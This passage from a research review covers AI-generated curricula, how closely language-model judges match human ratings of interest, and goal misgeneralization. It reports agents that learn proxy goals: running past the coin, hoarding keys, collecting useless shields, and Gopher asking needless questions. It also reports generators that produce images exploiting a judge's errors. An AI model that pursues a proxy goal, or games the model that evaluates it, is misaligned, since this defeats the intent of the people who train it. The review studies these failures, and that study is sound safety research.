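Some of VIP's success may come from practising on similar battles. Every task after the first two in the curriculum that Pantè and colleagues print in full involves Stalkers and Zealots, and VIP had almost no advantage on the Marine map. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only curricula also contained few Marine battles, yet they did far worse than VIP with Stalkers. The model is small and dates from 2024, so a current one would probably extract more information from the clips.

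### Success rates and proxy goals

All of these systems measure capability. DiCode counts points, VIP counts wins, and the others count completed tasks or valid solutions. None of them tests which goal the agent has learned, and their feedback can hide a proxy goal. Suppose the cheese in a maze is always in the corner, and the agent has learned to go to the corner. It succeeds every time, so its learning progress and $p(1-p)$ are both zero. VIP's prompt would recommend a harder task or a different map. Each system would treat the task as mastered and move on, although the agent may never have learned to look for cheese.

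Mitsides and colleagues did notice one problem with goals, when their agents collected ordinary rewards and ignored what a task was for. They could see this because the agents failed the task, but a proxy goal that works throughout training produces no such failures.

DiCode's prompt gives the language model four options: keep the goal but make the task easier, simplify the goal, add something new, or vary the task. The last option could expose some proxy goals. It is for an agent that does well on a designed task but badly in the full game, and the model is supposed to keep the goal and change the layout or the difficulty. In the first iron-armour task, for example, the furnace is always in the same place, so an agent might learn to go there instead of learning to find or build a furnace. This would fail in the full game, and the gap between the two success rates could prompt the model to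 vary the task. A proxy goal that also works in the full game would not produce this gap, so the model would have no such prompt to vary the task.

Other parts of the prompt discourage this kind of variation. Mitsides and colleagues ask for precise coordinates and tell the model to avoid changes that only make the agent more robust, unless these clearly help it progress in the game.

Video has an advantage here because it shows how an agent succeeds. One of the text-only StarCraft teams won fairly often by running away from an equal number of enemies, but failed completely when outnumbered. Someone might have predicted this failure from watching the earlier battles, but not from the win rate. Even a perfect observer, though, couldn't tell a proxy goal from the intended one without video of a level where the two lead to different behavior, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner.

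## How closely language models' judgments of interest match people's

OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting, but its experiments hardly test this. Its oracle followed rules that OMNI's designers wrote, and the human study in OMNI-EPIC didn't measure what people found interesting. Better evidence comes from studies in which people and models rated the same mathematics problems or board games, and from an experiment that replaced Picbreeder's users with models. None of these studies trained an agent on the models' choices.

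### Ratings of mathematics problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Matter of Interest*. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person spent at least a minute thinking about each of ten competition problems and rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models from five families rated the same problems 20 times each.

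Mishra and colleagues compared models' average ratings with people's using R², which here is the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, with the Mistral models at the top. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random groups and compared the two groups, which gave an R² of 0.72.

A model that scores 0.78 might seem to predict people better than people predict one another. But the benchmark compares half-sized groups, whose averages are noisier than those of the full group. A standard correction starts from the correlation between the halves, $r=\sqrt{0.72}\approx 0.85$, and estimates the highest R² that any judge could reach against the full group:

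$$R^2_{\max}\approx\frac{2r}{1+r}\approx 0.92$$

The best models come fairly close to average opinion but could still improve. The study covers only 18 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark runs from 0.53 to 0.87. One of the problems, "What is 28 + 13?", serves as a check on the participants. Almost any judge would find it dull, so a model can get a higher R² from this easy contrast without showing much judgment.

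Eight of the problems are hand-written variants of eight others, and four of these variants change only the numbers. For example, one pair involves counting backward from 100 by sevens, and the solver has to find the tenth number in the original and the fifth in the variant. These pairs resemble OMNI's "collect 2 wood" and "collect 9 wood", so they could help test whether people find numerical variants boring.

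The people who rated each variant were different from those who rated the original, and Mishra and colleagues report no separate comparison of the two. OMNI's judge has to decide how interesting a variant is for an agent that can already do the original. A comparison of the ratings would only partly capture this, because nobody saw both versions and each variant was rated by itself.

### Disagreement, difficulty and reasons

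Averages can match even when the individual ratings don't. Suppose half of the participants rate a problem 20 and the other half rate it 80, while a model rates it 50 every time. The averages are identical, although the model agrees with nobody. Mishra and colleagues therefore also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

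$$W_1=\int_0^{100}\left|F(x)-G(x)\right|dx$$

$F(x)$ is the share of people's ratings that are at or below $x$, and $G(x)$ is the same share for the model's ratings. In the example, the distance is 30 points.

Ratings from two random halves of the participants differed by 9.5 points on average. The closest model to people was Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, at 12.4 points. The others ranged from 15.6 to 21.9, with GPT-5 and o3 near the top of that range. Asking one of these models the same question 20 times is a poor substitute for asking 20 people. Mixing models worked better when ratings were pooled from three Mistral models and o3, which put them 9.1 points from people's. The distance was about the same when Mishra and colleagues chose the mix using some problems and tested it on others. Mixing GPT-5 and o3 didn't help, as their pooled ratings were 20.6 points from people's.

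Most of the models' interest ratings also closely track their difficulty ratings. Among people, the R² between the two ratings averaged 0.47 and varied widely. Among the reasoning models, it was 0.9 or more. Averaging may explain some of this gap, because each model rated a problem 20 times and each person only once, and averaging removes noise that would weaken the correlation. But Mistral 7B's R² was only 0.41, even with 20 ratings per problem.

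This is a problem for a curriculum that uses the judge to capture something the success rate can't. If the judge's judgments of interest mostly reflect difficulty, they add little to a learnability score. In OMNI-EPIC, which has no such score, they could push the system towards tasks that are too hard. The prompt given to GPT-4o there lists "not too easy" as one reason to call a task interesting.

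Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The competitors rated how much each of eleven reasons, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, makes a problem interesting. For every reason, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Each model answered the same questions 50 times, and most models gave only one or two different answers per reason. Only two models, both from Mistral, came close to the competitors' range.

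The competitors' most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, an elegant solution, and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. None of these reasons is the same as difficulty. But most of the Olympiad problems got only one or two ratings, so the survey can't show whether models and competitors agree about individual problems.

### Problems that models wrote

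People wrote all the problems in the main comparison. In a further experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 to write 90 interesting competition problems. The researchers removed 12 invalid ones, all by Mistral 7B, and chose 24 of the rest. Thirty new participants each rated 12 problems without knowing that a model had written them.

People liked many of these problems. Average ratings for each model's problems were between 59 and 63, with no significant difference among the three models. The highest-rated problem, at 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd and even positions have the same sum. A problem by Mistral 7B got 75.3, the second-highest rating in its batch, even though it is flawed. The task is to find the remainder when $d$ is divided by $i$, but the equations give $d=11.4$ and $i=3$, so there is no ordinary remainder.

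The models were much worse at predicting these ratings. The best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached a correlation of $r=0.336$, which is an R² of about 0.11 and not significantly different from zero (p = 0.109). With 24 problems, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about −0.08 to 0.65. Even the top of that range is an R² of 0.42, below the worst model's 0.48 on problems written by people. Luck may also have raised GPT-OSS-120B's score, since it is the highest among the models tested.

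Part of the drop probably occurred because problems that are all fairly good are harder to rank. The first set ran from a trivial sum to a hard system of equations, while the models wrote every problem in the new set to be interesting. With 15 ratings per problem, people's own averages are also uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the drop also comes from differences between problems written by models and those written by people. The two kinds formed separate clusters when they mapped the problems by the similarity of their text.

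Either explanation is a problem for a system like OMNI-EPIC. Another model, instructed to make the tasks interesting, writes every task that GPT-4o judges there, so the tasks have the same narrow range and unfamiliar style. The R² of 0.78 is more relevant to OMNI's experiment in Crafter, where people wrote the list of tasks. We also can't tell from how well a model agrees with people on human-written problems how well it will agree with them on the others. Across the models, the correlation between the two was −0.45, which was not significant.

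### Fun in new board games

The OMNI-EPIC prompt also counts a task as interesting if it is fun to watch. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar judgment with 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. In one game, for example, players need four in a row on a 7-by-7 board, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. More than 450 people took part. For each game, about 20 people rated how fun it would be, without playing it, and about 20 others estimated who would win.

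Models that gave a rating straight away were poor at predicting how fun people would rate a game. Models that reasoned first did better, but more advanced ones were not consistently closer to people. For some games, one group of people expected fun and another expected none, and most models missed this split.

A more capable model can match people's estimates of who would win less closely because its own estimates are more accurate than theirs. From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models got closer both to people's estimates and to the mathematically correct results. GPT-5 was closer still to the correct results, with an R² of 0.82 compared with 0.71 for o3 and 0.62 for people, but it was further from people's estimates. Fun has no correct answer, so this explanation may not apply to judgments of fun.

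Collins and colleagues also counted the factors that appeared in models' reasoning about how fun a game is. Nearly every answer included how challenging the game was and how much strategy it allowed, while 48% to 74% included novelty, depending on the model. The focus on challenge fits the strong link between interest and difficulty in the mathematics study, though there is no matching count for people. The lower figures for novelty suggest that a model acting as a judge won't reliably consider it unless instructed to, as in the OMNI prompts.

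### Picbreeder without people

Rating items one at a time is easier than repeatedly choosing which ones to build on. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated choices by replacing the people who bred images on Picbreeder with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

As on the original site, a small neural network draws each image by turning coordinates into colours, and random changes to the network produce variations. In each session, the model starts from a published image or from random ones. It chooses parents from 15 images, gets new variations on them, and repeats this for 20 generations before publishing one image with a title. New copies of the model rate the published images, and these ratings help determine which images later sessions can start from. Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran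 for 2,000 sessions, with six repetitions.

Earle and colleagues compared the results with records from the original site, using four measures. One is how well the archive's best matches depict 1,824 familiar objects. Another is visual variety. For this, they convert the images to lists of numbers and select 100 images, $c_1$ to $c_{100}$, that are far apart. They then find the smallest radius that puts every image $x$ within reach of one of them:

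$$\rho=\max_x\ \min_{1\le j\le 100} d(x,c_j)$$

The same formula applied to captions of the images measures variety of meaning. The last measure, tree balance, is low when a few images have most of the descendants.

| Who chose the images | Familiar objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
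| Model that sees only the current images | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, with a quarter of its steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The standard version produced recognizable images, but its archive was hardly more varied than one made by random choice. It often published dozens of slight variations on one image, such as a fox or a fishbone, and kept choosing the same images as starting points. When it could see only the current images, it repeated itself even more. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushroom shapes.

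Earle and colleagues also traced how a person and a model each arrived at an image of a car. The published images on the person's route included a face, an eye and a frog. The model's route went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues think this suggests that people make bolder leaps, but it is only one pair of examples.

These differences may not come from taste alone. Earle and colleagues say they gave the models no explicit objective, but their prompt includes the goal to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Stanley and Lehman warned against this kind of goal, and a model that follows it might well go from a car seat to a dashboard. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would choose if asked only for what it finds interesting. It also didn't have people rate the new images.

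In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. They told the agents to be curious but gave them no task. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Many activities recurred across agents, but each agent developed its own history.

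In one run, the agent spent much of the second half arranging the same twelve cubes into a new pattern every hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations. This resembles endlessly rearranging silverware. Resetting the island and the model's context every hour may have encouraged it. Still, agents that had been on the island generally did better than newcomers at later tests such as building a tall tower, so the time was not wasted overall.

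### Sameness across models

Using one model to check another provides less protection than it seems to if the models share blind spots. Two studies give some direct evidence that models' judgments are alike. In the mathematics study, the interest ratings of OpenAI's three models had an average correlation of 0.95 with one another. In the board-game study, models that answered without reasoning agreed more with each other than with people about who would win, even when the models came from different companies.

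Models also tend to write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and measured the similarity of the answers on a scale where identical texts score 1. For 25 leading models, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

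*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that this comparison exaggerates the effect. The original reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and such pairs typically have a similarity of about 0.7. Some of the effect remains, since pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with clearly different ideas. There is also no comparison with people, who have long described time as a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

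Jiang and colleagues also studied models as judges, but of quality rather than interest. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that models' scores matched people's less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this is expected, since any judge's correlation falls when the answers differ less. But a judge in open-ended training faces the same difficulty whenever it compares several decent tasks.

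These results give less reason to treat GPT-4o's check in OMNI-EPIC as independent of Claude 3 Opus's proposals. In the mathematics study, the best mixtures of models combined different families, which suggests choosing judges that disagree with one another.

### Selecting for the judge's approval

Even a fairly accurate judge becomes less reliable when a system searches for tasks that it will approve. Suppose a system generates 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest rating. That task is probably interesting, but it is also likely to be one that the judge overrates. If the ratings and people's interest follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, and $s$ is the judge's rating of a task in standard deviations above average, the task's expected interest to people is

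$$\mathbb{E}[\text{interest}\mid s]=r\,s$$

The highest-rated of 100 tasks scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average rating. Its expected interest to people is 2.2 standard deviations above average if the rating comes from the best judge of human-written problems ($r\approx 0.88$), but only 0.8 if it comes from the best judge of model-written problems ($r=0.336$).

This calculation assumes that $r$ stays the same, but it might change if the system trains the task generator on the judge's ratings. The generator could learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of tasks on which people have never checked the judge. Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen to any model of interestingness, in line with Goodhart's law. Neither their experiments nor OMNI-EPIC optimized hard against the judge. In OMNI-EPIC, the judge, GPT-4o, rejected very few tasks, and the generator,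 Claude 3 Opus, was not trained on its verdicts. The good results in both papers are therefore weak evidence about how accurate a judge would be under heavy optimization.

The Picbreeder experiment suggests what could go wrong. In the version with 1,000 personalities, each session began with a short character description. This version produced the greatest variety of meaning in the table, more than even people did. But noisy, mostly grey patterns with no recognizable subject made up 10% to 20% of the archive. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns work like adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a model's errors. Many sessions may have shaped the same pattern until models assigned different tastes could each interpret it as something that fit theirs.

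The personalities in the prompts may explain some of these patterns. They include a fondness for bad analogue television reception and for the tracking errors of magnetic tape, so a noisy image may fit the prompt exactly. But personalities can't be the only cause, because two smaller Qwen models produced archives that collapsed entirely into noise even without personalities.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called open-endedness with human feedback. It starts with a language model that can already judge, to some extent, what interests people. People then evaluate its judgments, it is retrained on their corrections, and the process repeats as often as necessary. The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to recognize qualities that people can identify but not easily define, such as a good backflip. The OMNI paper doesn't test the method.

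Judging by the mathematics study, the method would require people to rate the tasks that the generator is currently producing, because a judge's record on other tasks is a poor guide. It would also require many ratings, since the study's fifteen per problem left an uncertainty of about 14 points in either direction, and halving that would take about 60. A judge retrained to predict the average rating would still miss the disagreement among people, so a task that a few people find fascinating could score no better than one that everybody finds mildly pleasant. Each round of feedback corrects only the mistakes that people have seen, so they would have to keep rating tasks for as long as the generator is learning from the judge.

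## Which variation in training breaks a proxy goal

A judge could agree perfectly with people about which tasks are interesting and still approve a curriculum that leaves a proxy goal intact. Whether this happens depends on what kind of variation breaks a proxy goal. Researchers have studied this since 2022, mostly in small games and mazes where they can change one feature of the levels at a time.

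### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

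The training levels already varied a great deal, which is why the agents could handle new ones. Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further.

An agent that runs right sometimes hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the agent couldn't see the coin. Agents that had only ever found the coin at the end hit it somewhat more often than that, so they were drawn to it. The attraction was probably weak, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

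Ordinary variety may even be necessary for this kind of failure. Agents tend to memorize a small set of levels, but varied levels teach them skills that still work in new situations, even when they are pursuing the wrong goal. Training on more levels of the same sort can therefore turn an agent that fails in new levels into one that moves through them skillfully but runs past the coin.

### Variation in the wrong feature

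Moving the target around doesn't break a proxy that has nothing to do with location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze level. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. Whether they had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow objects. The training levels fit both goals, because every line was yellow.

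In another maze, Keys and Chests, the training and test levels differed only in the ratio of keys to chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Occasionally they spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory.

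Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in the language model Gopher, without any reinforcement learning. They gave it ten examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user about. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a needless question before answering, such as what 6 was. More examples with different letters and numbers would probably not have helped, because the proxy goal of asking at least one question fits them all. An example with no unknowns would have ruled out that goal.

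Sometimes several proxies fit the same levels. In CoinRun, running right and reaching the end wall normally require the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent kept running right and passed through. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. One training run had produced two different proxies, which ordinary levels would not have distinguished.

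### When a level counts as distinguishing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn these examples into a definition. As the background section explained, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the intended goal $R$. A level θ is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal:

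$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\not\subseteq\;\left\{\pi:\ V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\right\}$$

Whether a level is distinguishing always depends on which two goals are being compared. A maze with a yellow line in the middle is distinguishing if the proxy is "go to the corner", but not if it is "go to yellow things". Moving the cheese doesn't always make a level distinguishing, either. If walls cut the cheese off completely, no policy earns any reward, wherever the cheese is.

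Standard training maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels, but it doesn't always find the exact maximum. Suppose it ends within ε of the best possible average, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. At worst, this policy loses everything on the distinguishing levels, and it loses nothing on the others:

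$$\text{average loss}\ \le\ \alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0\ =\ \alpha\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may never correct it. After training, the same policy may face many more distinguishing levels. If their share is then β, it loses more than $\beta C$ on average. With $C=0.5$ and only distinguishing levels, it loses more than half of the maximum possible return.

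The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Which policy training finds also depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or comes up more often, as keys do compared with opened chests.

Training that gets within ε of the maximum can't end with this policy if $\alpha C\ge\varepsilon$, because the policy's average loss is more than $\alpha C$. This guarantee requires distinguishing levels to be common enough, and the loss from pursuing the proxy goal in them to be large enough.

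The cost may explain an odd result from Langosco and colleagues' maze with cheese. They first trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made this region larger step by step. To their surprise, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. If the cheese is near the corner, an agent can go to the corner first and pick up the cheese soon afterwards. At their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of ten steps reduces the return by only about 1%:

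$$1-0.999^{10}\approx 0.01$$

Even if every level had a detour like this, training with an error of 1% could leave the habit in place.

An agent loses more by missing the goal in CoinRun, because running past the coin usually earns it nothing. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random in the last 20% of each level, and this was enough for their agents to find it anywhere. The coin had moved only a short way, but it was no longer at the very end in most of the training levels, and an agent that missed it lost the whole reward.

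### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rare distinguishing levels on domain randomization. They built three grid mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, trained agents on a mix of ordinary and distinguishing levels, and tested them on both kinds. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate training share at which agents did well on distinguishing levels.

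| Maze | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

When the share was too small, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy goal and badly on the intended one, so they had kept their skills and learned the wrong goal. Both 10% figures are rough because 10% was the largest share tested below 100%.

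Langosco and colleagues' 2% for CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and they didn't test smaller shares. The result for the dish also depends on what the agent's input includes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish more prominent by including its position six times and the cheese's only once. When each position appeared once, domain randomization was fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing levels. The more often the dish's position appeared, the more easily the agents learned to go to the dish.

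Longer training helped a little, as expected if it brings the policy closer to optimal. When 0.1% of levels in the dish maze were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped making the mistake as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

### Situations the agent has to reach first

A distinguishing situation can also come up too late for short attempts to include it. In a game by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then collect apples.

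Shah and colleagues trained one agent on attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples, although shields had never earned it any reward. An agent trained on attempts of 100 steps met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200 steps. The longer attempts gave the agent time to reach a situation in which shields are useless, without adding any new objects or rules.

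This situation depends on the agent's skill, because a beginner would seldom destroy all the monsters. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent reached such a situation through its own progress. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it chopped well, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, it never recovered.

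Making attempts longer is easy once someone realizes that length matters. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation before deployment, and they point out that people often miss some even in image classification. For example, one system was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Whether a language model would think of such variations is a separate question.

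Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based methods can look for levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one without anyone naming the proxy, but they work only if such levels are available in training and the reward is correct. OMNI-EPIC's cube-pushing task with the faulty reward doesn't meet the second condition, because the robot is rewarded for approaching the target zone without the cube. Placing the cube and the zone at random is the right kind of variation, but it can't correct the goal while that reward remains.

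### Goals that persist when the task changes

An open-ended system trains on one task after another, so an agent may start a new task with a proxy goal from an old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with mazes that contained coloured shapes. For their main comparison, they trained 108 agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained 96 of them to reach another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first.

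The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs, leaving out near ties. Three patterns appeared in the two-stage agents:

- They kept their attraction to features of the first object, even if the second object had none of them.
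- If both objects shared a feature, the attraction to that feature grew stronger.
- The shared feature also limited how much the agents learned about the second object's other feature.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross was still strongly attracted to blue things and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross was more attracted to red than before, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

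Brown and Young's model of this process explains why. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a target $v^*$, and divides the increase equally among its features:

$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+\frac{v^*-\phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

Here $w$ lists the values of all the features, and φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. With a target of 1 and all values starting at 0, the results are:

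| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, red already supplies half of the value the agent needs, so the agent has less to learn about the cross. Diamonds keep their value because the new mazes don't contain any. The agent in the third row would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though it trained most recently on a cross.

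The full model also accounts for some features being more noticeable than others and for agents confusing features. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training and 0.368 for guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153, so what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order. Brown and Young used only one type of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each sequence of objects. Their agents also relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, so it is hard to predict which feature will become the proxy.

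The model also suggests what could remove an old goal. If a maze contains a second object that earns no reward, training lowers the value of the features that only this object has. The more likely the agent is to choose that object, the larger the reduction. A maze with both the old target and the new one is therefore a distinguishing level for the old goal, while a maze with only the new target leaves the old goal unchanged.

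A new task can be clearly different from the last one without correcting what the agent learned from it. OMNI-EPIC starts training on each new task with the policy from the most similar task already learned. Similar tasks are likely to share features, so if Brown and Young's findings also hold for OMNI-EPIC, a proxy based on a shared feature would grow stronger from one task to the next.

### Training that selects a policy

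A language model may already be able to act in several ways before reinforcement learning starts, and training can then change which of these it uses without changing any of them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this with small models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a billion-parameter model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical.

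Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

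They also analysed an idealized model that follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. If $r_i$ is the average reward of that policy in training and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture, the balance between two policies changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)-w_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

This formula does not include what the policies would do outside training. Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually disappear from the mixture. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that was more likely at the start increases its lead over the other for as long as worse policies remain. A policy that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues a proxy goal tie in this way when all the training levels are non-distinguishing.

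In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the questions with years and trained a model on those labelled 2025, then on those labelled 2026. The model learned to answer each set in turn, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. They present this as a warning about trying to keep a model safe by regularly retraining it on recent tasks. But all three policies they built into this model refused questions labelled 2027, so selecting among them could not have raised that accuracy.

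The experiment with Alice and Bob has a similar limitation, since neither policy answers both kinds of question. A third policy that answered both would have scored the same as Alice on questions labelled A, so training on those alone would have favoured whichever of the two was more likely at the start. Including some questions labelled B would have separated them.

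## Choosing training levels by the agent's regret

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which proxy goal to expect and could add levels that exposed it. People who train a new agent usually don't know. They can instead train it on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result, whatever the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether this prevents goal misgeneralization. They define the regret of a policy π on a level θ as

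$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose an agent has learned to go to the corner of a maze and stay there. If the cheese is in the corner, the agent's regret is zero. If the cheese is somewhere else, the best policy earns almost 1 and the agent earns 0, so its regret is almost 1. If walls cut off the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so the regret is zero again. Choosing levels by regret therefore selects mazes with reachable cheese outside the corner, regardless of how new or unusual they look, without anyone having to describe the proxy goal first.

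### A game between the agent and a level chooser

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced this kind of training as a game. One player chooses a distribution of levels, Λ, that makes the agent's average regret as large as possible, and the agent tries to keep it small:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

As the agent learns to reach the cheese in one kind of maze, its regret there falls, so the level chooser does better by switching to mazes where the agent still fails.

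Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best average return on every distribution of levels in the level space. The proof is short. An ideal policy that sees the whole level can do as well as possible in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the worst distribution, and so on whichever distribution it meets after training:

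$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

This argument applies however rare distinguishing levels are in training, since a policy that always goes to the corner still has a worst-case regret of almost 1. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best on every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The theorem doesn't cover levels outside the space.

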